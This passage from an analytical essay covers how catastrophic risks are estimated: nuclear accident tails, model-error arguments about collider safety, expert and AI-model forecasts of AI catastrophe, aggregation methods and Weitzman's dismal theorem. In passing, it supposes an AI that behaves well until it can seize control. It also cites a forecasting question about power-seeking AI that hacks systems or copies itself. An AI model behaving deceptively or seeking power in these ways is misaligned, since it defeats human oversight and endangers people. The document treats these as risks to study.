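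Still, a separate count gives a similar answer. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) puts the historical chance of an accident with the top official severity rating at 14% in any five years. At that rate, the chance of at least one such accident reaches 50% in about 23 years, close to the 27 years that Wheatley's draft gives for a loss at least as large as Chernobyl's. However, both counts include the same two giant accidents, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

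### The dispute over single-number forecasts

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), writing about COVID-19 in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that nobody should forecast quantities such as an average that depends on an arbitrary cap. Cirillo and Taleb had fitted a power law to the deaths from 72 historical pandemics, each of which killed more than 1,000 people, and found α below 1. With a tail that heavy, the average of past cases never converges. Even at α ≈ 1.13, where a true average exists, it would take about 10¹⁴ observations to estimate it as precisely as 30 observations do for a bell curve.

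Their alternative is to estimate the shape of the tail, because that estimate stabilizes much faster. The nuclear data support this. Removing Fukushima from the 59 large accidents since 1980 raises the estimate of α only from about 0.55 to 0.59, but it reduces the total cost of all accidents on record by 60%.

Their opponents were the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two statisticians. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2022) blamed the poor forecasts of the pandemic on bad data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' summary of the exchange, *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis thought that forecasts had exaggerated the danger and that governments needed more reliable information before making decisions worth billions. Taleb thought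 it was a mistake to base decisions on single-number forecasts at all.

Ioannidis and his co-authors also objected that Cirillo and Taleb had selected extreme cases, since tens of millions of outbreaks must have ended after a couple of deaths. Taleb and colleagues replied that they were studying pandemics above a stated size, and that α stayed below 1 in random subsets of 30 of the 72. This reply works because leaving out an outbreak with two deaths has no effect on a curve fitted only to outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths.

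They are less convincing on policy. They argue that waiting for better data is a mistake when the tail is fat, because the informative data come from the disasters themselves. But we can't learn from the tail exponent whether closing schools slows an infection or how much harm the closure does. World population also limits the deaths from any pandemic, so the true average death toll is finite, though perhaps too unstable to be useful.

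The two sides disagree less about single-number forecasts than the tone of their exchange suggests, since Ioannidis and colleagues also favoured careful modelling of whole distributions. Such modelling proved hard to do well. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* checked 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made up to four weeks ahead. During the big surges, the ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half. The disease was already spreading when these forecasts were made, and officials counted cases every week.

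### When the safety calculation may be wrong

Some feared disasters have no record at all, and the only figure comes from a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is conditional. It gives the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability that matters is

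P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Take a report that calculates a risk of one in a billion. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the calculation more precise would hardly change the answer.

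A 0.1% chance of serious error seems reasonable given the error rates in medicine. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. Physicists may be more careful, but they make mistakes too. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Its designers had expected 4 to 8 megatons because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

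Ord and colleagues argue that correcting an error in a calculated risk of one in a billion would almost always raise the estimate, because there is hardly any room for the risk to be lower. If the calculated risk were 10%, an error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They also consider whether their own argument is wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that the report's figure should stand, the weighted average of that figure and theirs is still about one in ten million.

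The least supported number in the example is the one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster if the safety argument fails. Finding a flaw in a safety argument only returns us to our earlier estimate of the risk, which for many imagined disasters is very low. If the risk given a flaw were one in a million, the total would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea what this number should be for a particle collider. Their argument shows that an estimate of one in a billion is too confident, but it does not establish that the risk is one in a million.

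### Colliders and the burning atmosphere

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in 2000, critics asked whether it might create a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. The main reply was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. This argument applies the rule of three with a very large n. One team used it to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the team's argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the calculated risk.

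Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it was safe. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so observers will always find that theirs has survived, however dangerous the universe is. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using the date of Earth's formation, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The safety case was flawed, as Ord and colleagues would expect, but the corrected risk estimate was lower than the original.

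Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might make tiny black holes that could destroy the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons for thinking it safe, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case the Earth would long ago have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If they lost their charge too, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. These three share some of their physics, so the true figure is higher, but having several arguments still helps more than making any one of them more precise.

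Ord and colleagues admired this approach but thought it insufficient. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a one-in-10,000 chance that the argument was flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument for a number that low. Others were far more confident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure, whatever the physics.

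The earliest case of this kind dates from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might make the nitrogen in the air undergo fusion and burn off the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others worked out that burning air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the full argument only in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and rested on little experimental evidence.

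Their conclusion was an inequality, so if their argument was sound, the risk was close to zero. This makes the first term in the formula above close to zero but doesn't change the second. With the same illustrative numbers, the risk in 1945 was still one in a million. Less than a decade later, the designers of Castle Bravo, at the same laboratory, overlooked a source of energy.

None of the more than 500 nuclear tests in the atmosphere since then has ignited it. This is much stronger evidence of safety than the rule of three implies, since applying the rule shows only that the risk was below 0.6% per test. The rule treats each test as an independent draw, but the same physics governed all of them. If a 50-megaton bomb does not ignite the air, a much smaller one is very unlikely to.

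### What carries over to AI

Nobody has a calculation that puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the claimed probabilities for AI are ["very far from tiny"](S1), in reply to the worry that tiny probabilities of huge disasters could justify banning anything.

The figures come from expert judgement, which has its own problems, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have nothing better. The model-error argument has little force for risks this large. If experts put the risk at 10%, a 0.1% chance that they are badly wrong barely changes the estimate, and a larger chance of error could raise or lower it.

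A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for AI than for reactors. A reactor design stays in service for decades, while developers replace their leading AI models within months. Years of safe operation by one model are some evidence that it is safe, but much weaker evidence that a successor with new capabilities will be.

AI risk is easier to estimate than collider risk in one respect, because people can observe AI's small failures. An analyst could collect incidents, choose a measure of loss and fit a power law, as Wheatley and colleagues did. This would work best if large disasters begin as small ones. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* treats a reactor core melt as a lesser incident that escalated, so it can use frequent minor events to help estimate the rate of rare severe ones. A faulty AI system that shuts down part of a power grid might fit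 the same pattern.

Other AI disasters might not arise from the same process as smaller incidents. Suppose an AI system behaves well until it is able to seize control, and then seizes it. The incident record would contain chatbot errors and botched software, and a curve fitted to them would describe the wrong process. Even for reactors, *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) needed a separate regime for the largest events after studying the minor ones in detail. It also attributed 95% of the risk to factors outside the plant.

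Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a sudden change of this kind mathematically. One number describes the state of an AI system, such as how misaligned it is. Another, the control parameter, varies at random and might stand for computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system. While the parameter is below a critical threshold, the system stays near a safe state and the loss is zero. Above the threshold, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one, with a loss that depends on the size of the jump. Perrier also assumes that the parameter has a real chance of crossing the threshold, and that the size of the jump grows without limit as the parameter approaches the threshold from above.

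Perrier concludes from these assumptions that the probability of an extremely large loss is essentially the probability of crossing the threshold, and that losses can follow a power law. The first conclusion is too strong because, if every loss is finite, the probability of exceeding a given size must shrink towards zero as that size grows, while the probability of crossing the threshold stays the same. The two probabilities can match only if crossing brings an unlimited loss.

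Perrier's main example does not fit the assumptions either. The size of the jump in that example grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so a system that has only just crossed barely moves. If the loss is the square of the jump, it is proportional to that distance. A control parameter that follows a bell curve would then give losses with a thin tail, and a fat tail would have to come from the parameter's own distribution rather than from the threshold.

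The model contains no data and cannot supply a probability of catastrophe. It does show how a record could consist entirely of zeros below a threshold and give no information about the losses above it. Perrier suggests monitoring the control parameter and keeping it well away from the threshold, but it is still unclear what that parameter would be in a real AI system.

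## Asking experts, forecasters and AI models for small probabilities

Researchers have no record of AI catastrophes and no tested theory of them, so they describe a disaster, set a date and ask people how likely it is to happen by then. Recently they have asked AI models too. The answers for this century range from a fraction of 1% to near certainty, partly because the questions differ.

### Writing the question

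Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the research on superforecasters, found that many experts make predictions too vague to check. His remedy, as Harford (2026) describes it in *The problem with P(doom)*, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Waiting doesn't work for forecasts of human extinction, but precise wording still helps. A usable question states how many people must die, how quickly, by what date, and what counts as AI having caused the deaths.

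An expert can consistently give very different probabilities of catastrophe depending on how much harm is needed to count as one. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to *New paper*, a summary of the same study, a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count, so one very expensive cyberattack would qualify. Other surveys count only disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and their probabilities for 2030 are below 0.5%.

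The format of the question also affects estimates, at least among people not used to small numbers. When researchers surveyed the public about human extinction, the median estimate was 5% with one phrasing and about one in 15 million with another. Specialists' estimates probably vary less, but few people have much practice in telling 0.1% from 0.01%.

Asking for a probability given an observable event makes the task easier. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* did this with 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Anyone can check whether a model has passed the test, and therefore which figure applies.

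### The tournament, the panel and the AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants made their own forecasts, refined them in teams and wrote out their reasons over four stages. The institute gave prizes for good rationales. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

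LEAP, the expert panel that supplied some of the growth forecasts above, asked its members about catastrophe in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets the threshold at a disaster directly caused by AI in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years, which is almost the same as the tournament's threshold.

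In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began to publish forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median of four leading models' answers. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The models estimate the probability of an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

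| Forecasters (median) | AI-caused event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO's four AI models, September 2026 | At least 10% of people die | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
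| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Discussion changed hardly any minds, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, although the organisers had hoped it would bring the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. Some of the gap may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out before the end.

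Different views about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a follow-up survey reported by Hadshar, superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so the ratio between the groups fell from about nine to six. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance, which looks low now. For anyone who considers AGI by then likely, their 1% is a better starting point than their 0.225%.

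LEAP's experts gave lower figures in 2026 than the tournament's AI experts did in 2022, despite four years of rapid progress. This does not mean experts have become less worried, because the tournament's figures come from only 30 AI experts, while LEAP's much larger and broader panel includes economists and policy specialists.

LEAP's experts think a catastrophe is more likely if AI progresses quickly. Their median probability is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, but 5% and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical work. In the faster scenario, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI.

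AIRO's 6% for 2050 is three times the LEAP figure. The four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The models can find earlier forecasts, including LEAP's, by searching the web, and they were trained on much of the same text, so four similar answers from them are weaker evidence than four independent ones.

### Higher figures from researchers and executives

Many people who build AI or study its safety give much higher numbers, often informally called "p(doom)". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%, as Harford reports. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% for extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates of about 20%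 from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives roughly 50% for superintelligent AI, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

Dissenters at the other end include Yann LeCun, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Others avoid numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

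These people are not all answering the same question. Scribner reports Amodei's number as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute describes 25% as his estimate of human extinction within a few decades. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies. Many of the estimates have no deadline. People with striking opinions are also more likely to appear on the public lists, whereas a panel includes people with little interest in the subject.

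Different expectations about the speed of progress also explain some of the difference. LEAP's figure conditional on rapid progress is 10% by 2100, which is at the bottom of the researchers' range. But Hubinger's 10% is for everyone dying within a single decade, so his estimate remains higher than LEAP's whichever scenario is assumed. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, gives 10% to 20% and adds that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

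### Which average to use

Suppose five forecasters give 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30% for the same catastrophe. The median is 1% and the mean is 7.3%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back into a probability gives about 1.6%.

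The choice can reverse a decision. The milder version of the hypothetical technology gains 10 units without a disaster and loses 500 with one, so it breaks even when the probability of disaster is just under 2%.

| Method | Combined probability | Expected value of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | +4.9 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | +1.8 |
| Mean | 7.3% | −27.3 |

The case for the mean is short. Suppose a minister thinks that each of the five is equally likely to be the one with the right probability. Then the minister's own probability of disaster is

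P = (0.1% + 0.5% + 1% + 5% + 30%) / 5 ≈ 7.3%

Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to safety arguments that might be flawed. Expected loss is proportional to P, so the spread of opinion around the mean doesn't affect it.

The mean's weakness is that it gives every forecast equal weight. The fifth forecaster supplies 6 of the 7.3 percentage points, and without that person the mean would be about 1.7%. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, one superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer alone adds about 0.25 percentage points to the mean, which is about 2,500 times the group's final median. The answer might have been a considered view or a slip, but it affects the mean equally either way.

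The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness. If the forecaster with the lowest estimate changes it from 0.1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean drops from 1.6% to 0.4%. The geometric mean is most suitable when forecasters have similar evidence and differ mainly through random misjudgement, because errors in small probabilities tend to be multiplicative, such as ten times too high or too low. It is less suitable when one forecaster may have understood something the others missed.

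An expected-value calculation therefore needs a mean, weighted by how much the decision maker trusts each forecaster, rather than a published median. The median is too low for this purpose when a few people give very high answers, but it can also be too high. AIRO's published figures for 2050 imply a mean of 5.25%, below the median of 6%, because one of the four models gave an unusually low estimate.

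*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, argues instead that "means are misleading". It uses a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which an AI takeover requires six steps. The essay draws on a survey of 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying their average answers for the six steps gives an 18.7% risk if AGI is invented. When asked for the overall risk directly, they gave an average of 23.2%. Both are far above the essay's headline figure of 1.6%.

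The difference comes from treating each step's probability as uncertain. Suppose a simpler model has two independent steps, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are four equally likely worlds, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median risk is 9%, but the mean is 25%, which is also the result of multiplying the two steps' average probabilities of 50%. With six steps the typical risk is lower still, because one low probability is enough to make the product low. The essay concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

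That may be right, but it does not lower the expected risk. The average risk across the four worlds is (1 + 9 + 9 + 81) / 4 = 25%, the same as simple multiplication gave. For independent steps, the average of the products always equals the product of the averages, so the survey's answers still imply about 18.7%. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, the true mean is higher.

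The distribution does matter if someone can find out which world we are in before deciding. A society that would refuse a 25% risk might go ahead after learning that its own risk is 1%. The essay recommends more research on this, for instance on whether AI is easy to align with human goals, and that recommendation still holds despite the problem with the essay's headline figure.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

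It would be easier to decide how much to trust each forecaster if they had a track record on this kind of question. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and it doesn't happen. A forecaster who gave it 1% receives a squared-error penalty of 0.0001, while one who gave the correct probability receives almost none. Raising an election forecast from 60% to 61% for the eventual winner reduces the penalty by about 0.008, which is roughly 80 times as much. A forecaster who overstates rare risks ten-thousandfold can therefore still get a better overall score than one who estimates them correctly, by being slightly more accurate about elections.

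The logarithmic score, the other common rule, depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then occurs, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to lean towards the higher end of their range.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody could detect systematic overestimation of tail risks. They imagine a forecaster F who knows the true probability of every event, and a forecaster G who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By their calculation, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that F is better under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

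These numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, and random variation between the questions is much larger than the difference between F and G. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. By the rule of three, if someone keeps giving 1% to practically impossible events, there is good evidence that 1% is too high after 300 of them fail to happen. A tournament on unlikely short-term events could therefore reveal the habit Narayanan and Kapoor worry about, but it wouldn't show that the same habit applies to AI.

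The outcome can never provide much evidence about which extinction forecasts were better, because nobody would be left to score them after an extinction, and survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1.03.

The tournament's organisers tried to avoid the long wait for outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Hadshar reports that those who did this best gave lower risks. The median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among all AI experts and 3% among the top-scoring fifth, who were only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group who talk to each other a lot, so their advantage may reflect familiarity more than insight. Reciprocal scores have correlated with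 accuracy on short-term questions, but nobody knows whether they do on questions about 2100.

Good results on ordinary questions show that a forecaster weighs evidence sensibly and is not wildly overconfident, but they are weaker evidence of accuracy about a type of event that has never happened. They do not guarantee accuracy about AI even in the short term. The tournament's first accuracy results, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in September 2025, showed that participants had underestimated AI progress.

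The same caution applies to AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests them on questions about economic statistics, conflict data, market prices and similar topics. In July 2026, the institute found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* adds that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is fair, and the institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

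A tougher comparison is with the prediction-market prices that forecasters on ForecastBench see before they answer. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters and found none that beat those prices after correcting for the number of tests. Forecasters who add little to a market price may still be excellent at reading evidence, but for an AI catastrophe by 2050 they have no reliable market price to start from.

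### What would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute later had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk work through their disagreement. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The mean of the two figures is 10% and the geometric mean of their odds is 1.7%, but neither number represents either group's view.

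The gap does not seem to come from a lack of effort or understanding. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the disagreements stemmed from worldviews that go beyond AI. If so, more discussion of AI is unlikely to bring agreement, and the two sides will have to wait to see what happens.

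For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for developments that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their own estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of that probability would change if the event did or did not happen.

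A question scores well if it combines a big change of mind with a reasonable chance of happening. For instance, imagine someone who puts extinction at 1%, gives a warning event a 10% chance, and would go up to 5% if it happened. To be consistent, this person must go down to about 0.56% if it doesn't happen, because

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.56% ≈ 1%

A forecaster's estimate of the risk is most likely to fall slightly, but will occasionally rise a lot. Years without a warning event should therefore slightly lower the estimates of both sceptical and concerned forecasters.

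McCaslin and colleagues expressed each question's value as a percentage of the maximum, which a question would reach only if its answer settled the matter.

| Question, with the latest date for the event | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (2050) | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement (2030) | 3.55% |
| Deep learning reaches a revenue threshold (2030) | 1.68% |
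| Developers must disable a power-seeking AI at high cost (2050) | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible (2030) | 1.37% |

The best of the popular AI questions on existing forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But the best question captured only about a sixteenth of the possible value for these superforecasters, which suggests that no single event short of the catastrophe itself is likely to end the dispute.

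Experts, whose average estimate of extinction was 17%, cared more about whether developers had managed to align AI with human goals, while superforecasters cared more about concrete harm. This is weak evidence, because there were only eight raters and the sceptics and concerned participants came almost entirely from different professions. But it suggests that a laboratory result on alignment could alarm one group but not the other.

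One of the listed events, power-seeking by an AI, now looks less remote. The question covers an AI that hacks systems, copies itself or gathers resources, and Scribner mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. However, an incident counts only if developers also tried to disable or destroy the system at a cost of more than $5 million.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

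Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise and as a help to private decision makers, but think governments should not rely on them. Narayanan is not against forecasting AI in general, and co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. He and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction.

Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement to estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting similar past events, as an insurer does, helps little because extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide almost no evidence about either question. Physicists can relate an asteroid's size to its frequency and to the damage it would do, but no comparable theory covers technology and government. In the 2022 tournament, personal judgements varied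 enormously. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, at least a hundred times what a quarter of the superforecasters gave.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it, and in some circles giving a high number signals commitment. In their view, a democratic government must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to those affected, such as companies that want to release open models, and a guess is not an adequate justification.

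Irving concedes the imprecision but would act anyway. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of his essay in *TIME*, the basic disputes about AI will stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. This is a good answer to anyone who would wait for agreement, but it does not help a government decide how much to do, and it would equally justify acting on any feared disaster that nobody can rule out.

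Another reply draws on Friedman's point about betting. A government that declines to restrict AI is acting as though the risk were low enough to accept, and it has no better evidence for that than its critics have for their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restricting people's freedom needs more justification than leaving them alone. That is a reasonable political principle, but it assigns the burden of proof without helping to estimate the risk.

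The possible biases point in different directions. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress, and LEAP's experts think that faster progress raises the risk, so forecasters may well underestimate the risk too. The high dropout rate among experts in the tournament could have biased the results either way, by removing busy sceptics or busy pessimists. Correcting the published numbers by a fixed amount in either direction would be rash.

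How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Of the five forecasters whose estimates ranged from 0.1% to 30%, three would approve a technology that breaks even at a 2% risk and two would refuse it, so their forecasts don't support a firm recommendation. But all five would support a precaution that is worthwhile if the risk exceeds 0.01%. Similarly, in the tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed about eightfold, yet when Hadshar and the institute compared how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. However, superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI when dividing a budget of $50 billion from scratch.

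Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation, but he sees some promise in forecasts of smaller harms, which people can check. LEAP's median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. Both expect an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. That implies roughly a one-in-three chance in the next nine years. By seeing whether it happens, people could learn something about the forecasters, but less about the larger risk, which need not grow out of smaller accidents.

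## When rare outcomes decide a cost-benefit analysis

Surveys give rough probabilities of catastrophe, but a cost-benefit analysis also needs a value for each outcome. In 2009 Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem, which shows that under common economic assumptions, uncertainty about the probabilities can be enough to make a rare disaster outweigh everything else in the calculation. He was writing about climate change, but he listed "runaway computer systems", biotechnology and asteroids among the other dangers that might need the same treatment.

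### The dismal theorem

Weitzman sets today's consumption at 1 and asks how much of it people should give up for one guaranteed extra unit about two centuries from now. That depends on marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, which rises as people get poorer. He assumes constant relative risk aversion, which means that γ is the same at every level of wealth and marginal utility at consumption C is C^(−γ). If γ is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people left with 1% of it. The argument has five steps:

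1. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption, so that −1 means 37% of today's level and −2 means 14%. Weitzman writes Y = μ + sZ, where μ is the average, Z is a random shock and s is a scale parameter that stretches the shock. For the climate, s stands loosely for how strongly temperatures respond to greenhouse gases.
2. If Z follows a bell curve and s is known, Y has a thin tail and expected marginal utility is finite.
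3. In fact nobody knows s. An analyst starts with a prior, meaning beliefs held before seeing the data, in which the probability of s is proportional to s^(−m), and updates it on n observations.
4. Averaging over the values of s that remain possible gives a forecast that looks like a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. Far below the average, the probability density of Y shrinks only as |Y|^(−(n+m)).
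5. Marginal utility, e^(−γY), grows exponentially as Y falls. Exponential growth eventually beats any power, so expected marginal utility is infinite.

Suppose n + m is 20 and γ is 2. As Y goes from −20 to −40, its density falls by a factor of about a million, while marginal utility rises by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷. With more observations, Y must be more negative before the rise in marginal utility outweighs the fall in density, but this still happens eventually for any finite number of observations.

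Taken literally, this means people should sacrifice nearly everything for a slightly safer future. Weitzman did not recommend that, and the extreme outcomes behind the infinity make little physical sense. At Y = −40, the world's annual consumption would be worth less than a tenth of a cent.

### A floor under consumption

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die. He derives it from something like the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people pay $1,000 to reduce the risk by one in 10,000, the value is $10 million. Weitzman's version, λ, is measured in years of consumption per person and covers the loss of civilisation, or even of all life on Earth. The floor is

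D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1))

With γ at 2, this simplifies to 1/(1 + λ), and the share of consumption people would give up to remove a probability q of the catastrophe is qλ/(1 + qλ). For a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, the results are:

| λ, in years of consumption | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
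| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

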